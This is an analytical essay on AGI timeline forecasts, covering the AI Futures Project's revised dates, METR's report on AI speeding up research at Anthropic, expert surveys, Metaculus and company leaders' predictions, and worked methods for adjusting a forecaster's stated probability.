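| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
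| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Suppose Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, November 2027, passes without one, and then his next median passes too. If he only ruled out the dates that had passed, his new median would be the 87.5th percentile of his original forecast, which is still before April 2030. That leaves him little room to name a later date without changing his forecast. Lifland could miss two medians and reasonably name a date decades away, because his original forecast had a very long tail.

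The November forecast is stricter. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has slowed development down, every author's median date will pass at the same time, which should count as one miss.

### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

The team's first model extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The team had to judge how fast this horizon would grow and how long it would have to be before an AI could replace programmers.

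Lifland told AXRP that he gave 45% to steady exponential growth, 45% to something faster and 10% to something slower. He argued for faster growth on the grounds that AI should eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. The horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He said that perhaps the method's biggest limitation is the difficulty of deciding when growth becomes faster than exponential. His estimate depends partly on intuitions about whether progressing from a hundred-year task to a 500-year task is easier than progressing from a one-minute task to a five-minute one.

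During 2025 he corrected the model, and his dates moved later. He also cited "downlift", evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 that February because of an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. But he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had really shaped his intuitions. In August he credited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher.

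These are decent reasons, and the corrections do not all seem to have moved the dates in the same direction. In the new model, Lifland gave a 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, which by itself would make the dates earlier, but the model as a whole gave later ones.

Some of the earlier changes have weaker explanations. Lifland moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he admits in the AI Futures Project's record that he forgets why. He thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had been correcting for that influence, on the theory that people who work on AI safety tend to expect AGI soon. His account is unusually candid, and it is also a reason not to treat the team's members as fully independent forecasters.

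In April 2026 the dates moved earlier because coding AI was improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues had new measurements, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. METR published those measurements, so critics could check them. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. (For this requirement he used a stricter horizon, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time.) At one doubling every four months, a threefold cut saves

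log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3 months.

That is roughly a third of the movement in his Automated Coder date that spring, and it is based on an impression. The share is approximate because the real model is more complicated.

The August update added a method that outsiders can follow more easily. Define "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so that an uplift of 1 means no help. Assume that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at which AI replaces programmers at 20. The time left is then

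log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. He settled on November 2027 for his overall forecast, using a fuller model in which AI speeds up its own development.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| 1.2, top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
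| 1.04, bottom of that range | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

So the answer depends heavily on the uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well. METR thought its study understated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff surveys at an AI company probably overstate it.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. The agreement warrants some caution because the authors chose the inputs and concede that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also looked at results from the simple formula before settling his inputs.

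### Grading the scenario

The group also checks itself by comparing events with its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for the slower growth they expected in spending on computers and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

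Individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, but the team had drawn that curve wrongly. Compared with a central run of the model at the scenario's speed, time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace.

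The authors later revised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This probably raised the figure, since SWE-bench was one of the worst misses. They also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. People who grade their own work make many small choices like these, and readers should allow for them.

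However, the scenario was deliberately faster than the authors' medians, so 75% of its pace is a better result than it may seem. Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028, which implied very roughly three quarters of the scenario's pace if the scenario puts AGI in the second half of 2027. Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 40%. Actual progress has therefore been close to the pace implied by Kokotajlo's original median and well ahead of that implied by Lifland's, which suggests that both moved their dates too far back in 2025.

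### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the evidence behind the latest change. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and received no payment except free use of the company's models.

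They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Their main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

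METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same share gives a speed-up of 1.3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still thinks the central finding is significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

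Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. The team estimated that AI's contribution to AI progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February it had been one of the measures lagging behind the scenario. Some of that change must be real, but a swing from behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months also shows that people are still learning how to estimate this quantity.

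The team tried several ways of turning the finding into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speeds up for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
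| Trend in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods extend a recent trend and much of the data comes from one company.

The February 2027 figure deserves particular suspicion, because it comes from the few runs in which a model that had just failed happened to be right. Consider someone who trusted the August model completely and so gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance. Suppose METR would produce a report like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. (Both figures are invented.) After reading the report, this person should put the chance of so large a speed-up at

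(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

The team went much further than that, so it must have doubted its model more than it doubted METR. It may well have been right. Anthropic's own data supported this, and in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But the team also says it couldn't reach strong conclusions about why its model had gone wrong. Forecasters in that position should usually become less certain, so it is a little strange that Lifland, whose 90% date for an easier milestone had been 2070, ended up expecting a particular year.

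### Too slow or too fast

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. This is also a change of mind, since Tadepalli earlier wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings.

One objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other kinds of work. METR studied only AI research, so its report should not change their minds. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat the two milestones separately. It weakens the 35% to 65% forecast but not the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

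Tadepalli's other main objection is about the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

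AI may also help Anthropic's staff less than they think. In informal polls they reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which few of those researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that people work about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

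Multiplying 1.24 by 1.1 gives about 1.4, the same as METR's figure when it includes other developers. That may be a coincidence. The OpenAI answers come from a different company and compare new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so they leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, asking people what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they feel. The objection about experimental computing power also needs an answer, and METR's public evidence doesn't contain one.

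Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which has caught up on public benchmarks despite apparently having weaker internal models to help its researchers. If AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, the leading companies would probably be pulling away. This evidence is only suggestive, because the gap between the companies' unreleased models may not have closed.

Mowshowitz thinks the team moved in the right direction but too far. Mowshowitz considers a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 unless progress slowed. Mowshowitz objects more sharply to the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a document released with Claude Opus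 5.5 six weeks earlier had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The forecasters had some excuse for waiting, because AI companies have an interest in saying that their products are transforming research, and an outside group's measurement deserves more weight than the companies' own. But the forecasters could have moved their date at least partway in September, when the document was published. The delay fits the pattern in their dates, where one move has usually been followed by another in the same direction.

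If the team has been updating too slowly, as one critic says, its next revision should again move the date earlier. If it overreacted to one heavily redacted report, as the other says, the next date should be later, and by more than the passing of time would explain.

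## AGI dates from surveys, company leaders and forecasting panels

Critics often treat the AI Futures Project's dates as the latest in the AI field's long run of failed predictions. They usually start with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

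All of these dates lapsed, most of them by decades. Simon and Minsky were badly overconfident, but the dates are weak evidence that either man kept postponing the same prediction. Chess and "any work" are different events, and Minsky disowned the quotation that comes closest to giving a second date for the same event. Critics also quote Simon's 1958 statement that "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of human beings", which the roboticist Brooks (2019) reprints. It may have been wrong, but it was a claim about what computers could already do, so it doesn't belong in a record of predictions.

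### Twenty years ahead

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first serious attempt to study the field's predicted dates together. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) drew on a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those 95 placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that nobody will soon ask whether the prediction came true.

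Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation, sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AGI will arrive just within their own lifetimes so that they can hope to see it. If so, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before each forecaster's expected year of death. They found no such clustering.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise didn't help in predicting AGI. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that error, but it comes from published predictions, and someone who expects AGI in 300 years has little reason to publish one.

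A prediction made in 2012 with a wait of 15 to 25 years falls between 2027 and 2037, so most of the latest predictions in the collection can't be checked yet. The cluster shows that different people predicted similar waits at different times. Finding out whether the predicted date keeps moving later requires asking the same kind of people the same question repeatedly.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

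AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions have stayed identical since 2016. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what employers have adopted. Each date is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

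| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Wait | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

Researchers' date for machines that are better than people at every task has not moved later. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey. If the yearly chance of such machines arriving were constant, six years without them would have moved the date to 2067. It moved to 2060 instead, so the researchers must have seen something encouraging. In the next survey, little more than a year later and after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

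The date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. In 2023 it was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for machines that can do every task, even though such machines could surely do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from the wording and not from differences between the people asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. A source can accurately cite either 2047 or 2116 as what AI researchers think.

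The arithmetic matters too. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must then fit a smooth curve to each set of answers and combine the curves, with several judgement calls on the way. Suppose one researcher's median is 10 years away and another's is 100, both with constant hazard rates. Halfway between the two medians is 55 years. Averaging their probabilities year by year, however, gives a combined median of 26 years, because

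½ × (2^(−26/10) + 2^(−26/100)) ≈ 0.50.

Changing the method between two surveys could shift the forecast date by decades. Repeating the same method avoids that, but the respondents may still differ. AI Impacts drew its 2022 respondents from two conferences and its 2023 respondents from six, so some of the 13-year revision between those surveys might reflect who answered.

In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered the fourth wave of the survey. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again.

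Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median expert date of about 2040 to 2050 from answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The researchers surveyed ten years later gave roughly the same date. But Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, while the later researchers were asked about one that could do every task better than anyone. That is much harder, so giving the same date for it amounts to expecting AI sooner.

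### Metaculus and the panel of 2026

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can revise a prediction at any time, so the record is much more detailed. To count as AGI under the site's main question, a single system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The last requirement needs a capable robot, so an AI that could do every office job might not qualify.

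In the early 2020s the Metaculus median for AGI was several decades away, but it fell steeply in 2022 and 2023. In December 2024 it was 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) gives the February 2026 forecast as a 50% chance by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029. Both dates had moved two years later in fourteen months. Under a constant hazard rate, the passage of time alone would have moved them by fourteen months.

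FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, follows a group of people with good track records and compares when they expect most purely cognitive work to be automated. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Some then moved them later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. FutureSearch admits that the forecasts don't always fit its single definition well.

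In 2025, forecasters had a good reason to move their AGI dates later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a hope that training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make them better at messier work. Something similar had happened when companies trained models to follow instructions. This time the models got far better at mathematics and code but improved much less at other tasks. This was new evidence about AI, and ignoring it to look consistent would have made a forecaster's predictions worse.

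The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

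These dates assume that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, a condition that is easy to miss. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when it would happen if it did. The unconditional median is therefore the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' 50% date is 2050 and their 75% date is 2065, so the 62.5% date is roughly halfway between them, around 2057. This figure is only approximate, since medians of many people's answers don't form a single forecast, but a newspaper that sets 2050 beside the Metaculus date is comparing different quantities as well as different events.

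This was the panel's first AGI date, so there is no revision to test yet. The institute did repeat one question, which asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are small, and about three quarters of the 264 stayed within a point of their first answer.

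The panel's 2050 was 24 years away when the experts gave it, and the researchers' 2047 was also 24 years away in 2023. A sceptic could fairly point out that both fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. But in 2016 the researchers' date was 45 years away, so they had not always said "about twenty years".

### Company leaders and other individuals

Individuals' dates are less tidy than surveys, and far more people hear them.

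| Who, and when | Event | Date given | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | Within five years | Lapsed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Lapsed |
| Musk, by early 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | Weeks left |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI that could surpass human intelligence | By 2027 | Open |
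| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Three to six months | Lapsed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce | 2025 | Disputable |
| Demis Hassabis, by early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, since 1999 | Computers match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Open |

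Musk's rows show a rolling postponement, much like the one for his self-driving cars. His wording shifts a little each time, but a listener in 2020, 2024 or 2026 would have come away thinking that machines would overtake us very soon. The predicted date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and about 16 months away in August 2026.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Amodei, Altman and Hassabis) had all predicted AGI within five years. That deadline runs to about 2030, so nobody can yet count the predictions as failures. Amodei's nearer prediction, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, did not come true, at least not across the industry. Altman's nearer prediction, about AI agents, is harder to judge because he wrote that they "may" arrive and did not say how many would count.

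Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has kept his date for 27 years. This consistency impresses people more than it should. Much happened between 1999 and 2026 that ought to have moved any forecast, whether earlier or later, and a date that never moves is evidence that its author isn't using new information. He could still be right, and would then deserve credit for a remarkable early guess, but not for 27 years of good judgement. He also made his claim easy to score by betting publicly in 2002 that, by 2029, a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the computer from a person.

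Patel, who hosts a podcast on which many AI researchers appear, moved his date earlier instead. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main new evidence, which is public, was that AI had progressed in mathematics at a speed he had not predicted.

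### Most forecasters were too slow

In March 2025 a writer named Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he checked what various groups had predicted over the previous 18 months. The comparison includes his own forecasts, because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
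| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

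Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two questions, so the typical forecast missed by more than his did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would take six months, it took six to 18.

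That correction is useful, and it fits Amodei's claim about code quite well. Extending his six-month deadline to 18 months moves it to September 2026, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, though his claim was not limited to them. But the rule comes from short deadlines for products and test scores. Turning "AGI in two years" into "two to six years" assumes that deadlines for a much bigger event slip by the same factor, and there are no completed cases to check that against.

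The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report, put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

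He gives two reasons for his errors, both of which could easily recur. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also expected scores to rise by equal steps. If progress instead multiplies a low score, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so systems can do badly on a test for years and then master it within months.

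Todd scored many forecasts before their deadlines, which biases his comparison in a way he doesn't discuss. If a forecaster predicts 32% by December and the score reaches 94% in September, the miss is already certain, but a score that is behind in September may still catch up by December. Early scoring therefore identifies forecasts that were too slow before those that were too fast. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may yet prove too fast. The bias can't explain misses as large as those in mathematics, but his claim that "almost everyone" was too slow might weaken a little once all the deadlines have passed.

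### How the same field can be early and late

A list of lapsed dates has the opposite bias, because it can contain only predictions that were too early. The researchers predicted 2054 for an event that came in 2026. They were wrong by 28 years, but their prediction will never appear on such a list.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of "the loudest public predictions about AI", using AI models to check its verdicts. By September 2026 it had graded five, four as misses and one as a hit. The misses were Musk's 2025 date, Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, Altman's forecast about agents, and a 2016 remark by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The hit was an AI gold medal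 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said only that the chance was at least 16%.

The low success rate of 20% is compatible with Todd's finding, although the two seem to point in opposite directions. The predictions that get the most attention are mostly early ones, and early dates are the first that can be checked. The typical forecaster on a panel gets less attention and predicts a later date.

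Sceptics' errors are especially easy to overlook. In 2018 Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about cars, AI and space, and promised to score them every year until 2050 without editing the originals. Many take the form "no earlier than", so a year in which nothing happens can only count in their favour. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened a very similar service to the public in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks's definition also ruled out remote operation, so whether Waymo's service counts is arguable, but on an ordinary reading his date was several years too late. To his credit, he uses different colours for predictions that proved too pessimistic and those that proved too optimistic, a distinction found in few other scorecards.

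A writer who pools all forecasts as "AI predictions" can produce a trend in either direction. Going from Musk's 2025 to the expert panel's 2050 makes AGI seem to have been postponed by 25 years, while going from the researchers' 2060 in the 2022 survey to Metaculus's 2033 makes it seem 27 years closer. The *Scorecard* does something like this when it says that "expert medians" fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. Its own table gives 2033 as the figure for Metaculus and 2040 for the academic researchers, who had actually said 2047.

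Musk has kept postponing his AGI date, Kurzweil has not changed his, the surveyed researchers have moved theirs earlier on the main question, and the Metaculus forecast moved much earlier and then slightly later. Musk's long record of failed predictions is a reason to discount his forecasts, but it has almost no bearing on a survey of people who may never have believed him.

### Milestones are not AGI

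If forecasters underestimated AI progress, it doesn't necessarily follow that AGI will come sooner than they think. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted AI test scores for 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

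So people can agree about the tests and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for dates decades away. Erdil's forecast doesn't depend on test scores rising slowly, because he thinks they are a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job. By the likelihood ratio, a high score that both men expected favours neither forecast. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, after the progress that Todd describes, Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

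A forecaster whose late date did rest on slow milestones should now move it earlier. This may apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at three hours and six minutes, and in October Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, anyone whose 2050 date assumed that this would happen in 2030 will need to revise it.

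Mathematics is the hardest case to interpret. The researchers had predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054, later than their 2047 date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates don't quite contradict each other, since AI could surpass every mathematician and still fail at a problem that had defeated them all. But they do mean that the researchers expected such a problem to be roughly the last thing AI would manage, and AI solved one while it still couldn't do many ordinary jobs. The result may therefore be better evidence that they misjudged which tasks are difficult than that AGI is close. Patel draws the stronger conclusion that what happened to mathematics will happen to AI research. His conclusion depends on AI research resembling mathematics in having answers that a machine can check quickly, and in 2025 progress on checkable problems disappointingly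 did not spread to problems that are harder to check.

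## Turning a revised date into a probability and a decision

After recording a source's dates, testing them and weighing the reason for the latest one, a reader still has to decide how likely the event is. Suppose the source gives a 50% chance that the event will happen within four years, with a constant hazard rate. The reader's own estimate should take into account both the source's record and whatever the source knows. There are three sensible ways to adjust the 50%, and the choice depends mostly on how much the reader knows about the source.

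### Stretching the source's intervals

If a source's past waits were 1.5 times as long as it predicted, a reader can multiply its next predicted wait by 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something like this to their own scenario after finding that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gave them 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. At 84% of the expected pace, a median forecast of four years becomes 4.8 years, and the chance of the event within four years falls from 50% to 44%. At 58%, the median becomes 6.9 years and the chance falls to 33%.

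A source can also be overconfident without being early or late on average. Suppose it has given date ranges for twenty events, each with a stated 80% chance of containing the true date, but only ten of the ranges contained it. Its 80% ranges have then performed like 50% ranges. Under a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the true standard deviation is about 1.9 times what the source believes. If its next range is 2029 to 2033, the reader should widen it by that factor, to roughly 2027 to 2035.

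Stretching a forecast suits a source whose many past forecasts of similar events have resolved with a fairly steady error. Company leaders' product deadlines nearly fit this description, since Todd found that their "six months" meant six to 18 months. Stretching doesn't suit a source that has missed three dates for one enormous event, because the event still hasn't happened and the missed dates give only a minimum for the error.

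### Working from the evidence instead

A reader can also set the date aside and judge the evidence behind it. This works when the evidence is public, the reader can follow it, and the source has added little to it. The AI Futures Project's date of November 2026 rested largely on METR's report about Anthropic, so the date adds little for someone who has read that report, and counting it as further support would count the report twice.

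A reader who judges the evidence directly takes over the forecaster's job and can make the same mistakes. Tadepalli at first accepted that AI made Anthropic's researchers about seven times faster, but later doubted the staff polls behind such figures. One reason was the wording of the question, since people might say that AI made them 12 times as productive but would probably hesitate to say the equivalent, 1,100% more productive. Someone without the time or knowledge to catch such problems is better off adjusting the source's own figure. Judging the evidence is also impossible when a prophet reports a private revelation, because none has been published.

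### Mixing hypotheses about the source

The record is often too short to show exactly what is wrong with a source, and the evidence is too hard to judge alone. The reader can then list several hypotheses about the source's reliability, give each a weight, and take the weighted average of the probabilities they imply.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of the event within four years | Weight × chance |
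|---|---|---|---|
| The source is calibrated | 0.4 | 50% | 20.0% |
| Things take twice as long as it says | 0.4 | 29% | 11.7% |
| Its dates are uninformative | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 33.7% |

Under the second hypothesis the median wait is eight years, so the chance within four is 1 − 2^(−4/8), or 29%. The 10% is a background figure, the probability the reader would have given without hearing of this source. The answer is about 34%, and the reader's median wait is about seven years. The 34% is a substantial discount but still more than three times the background figure.

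The weights are judgements, so it helps to see how much each one matters.

| Change to the calculation | Chance within four years |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Move 0.2 of the weight from "calibrated" to "twice as long" | 30% |
| Move 0.2 of the weight from "calibrated" to "uninformative" | 26% |
| Replace "twice as long" with "three times as long" | 30% |
| Lower the background figure from 10% to 1% | 32% |
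| Raise the background figure from 10% to 30% | 38% |
| Move 0.2 of the weight from "twice as long" to "half as long" | 43% |

Of the doubts, the weight on "uninformative" affects the answer most. While that weight is small, the exact background figure matters little. The answer would fall to 15% only if the reader were about 80% sure that the source's dates carry no information. Few records justify that much confidence, and three missed medians are not nearly enough by themselves.

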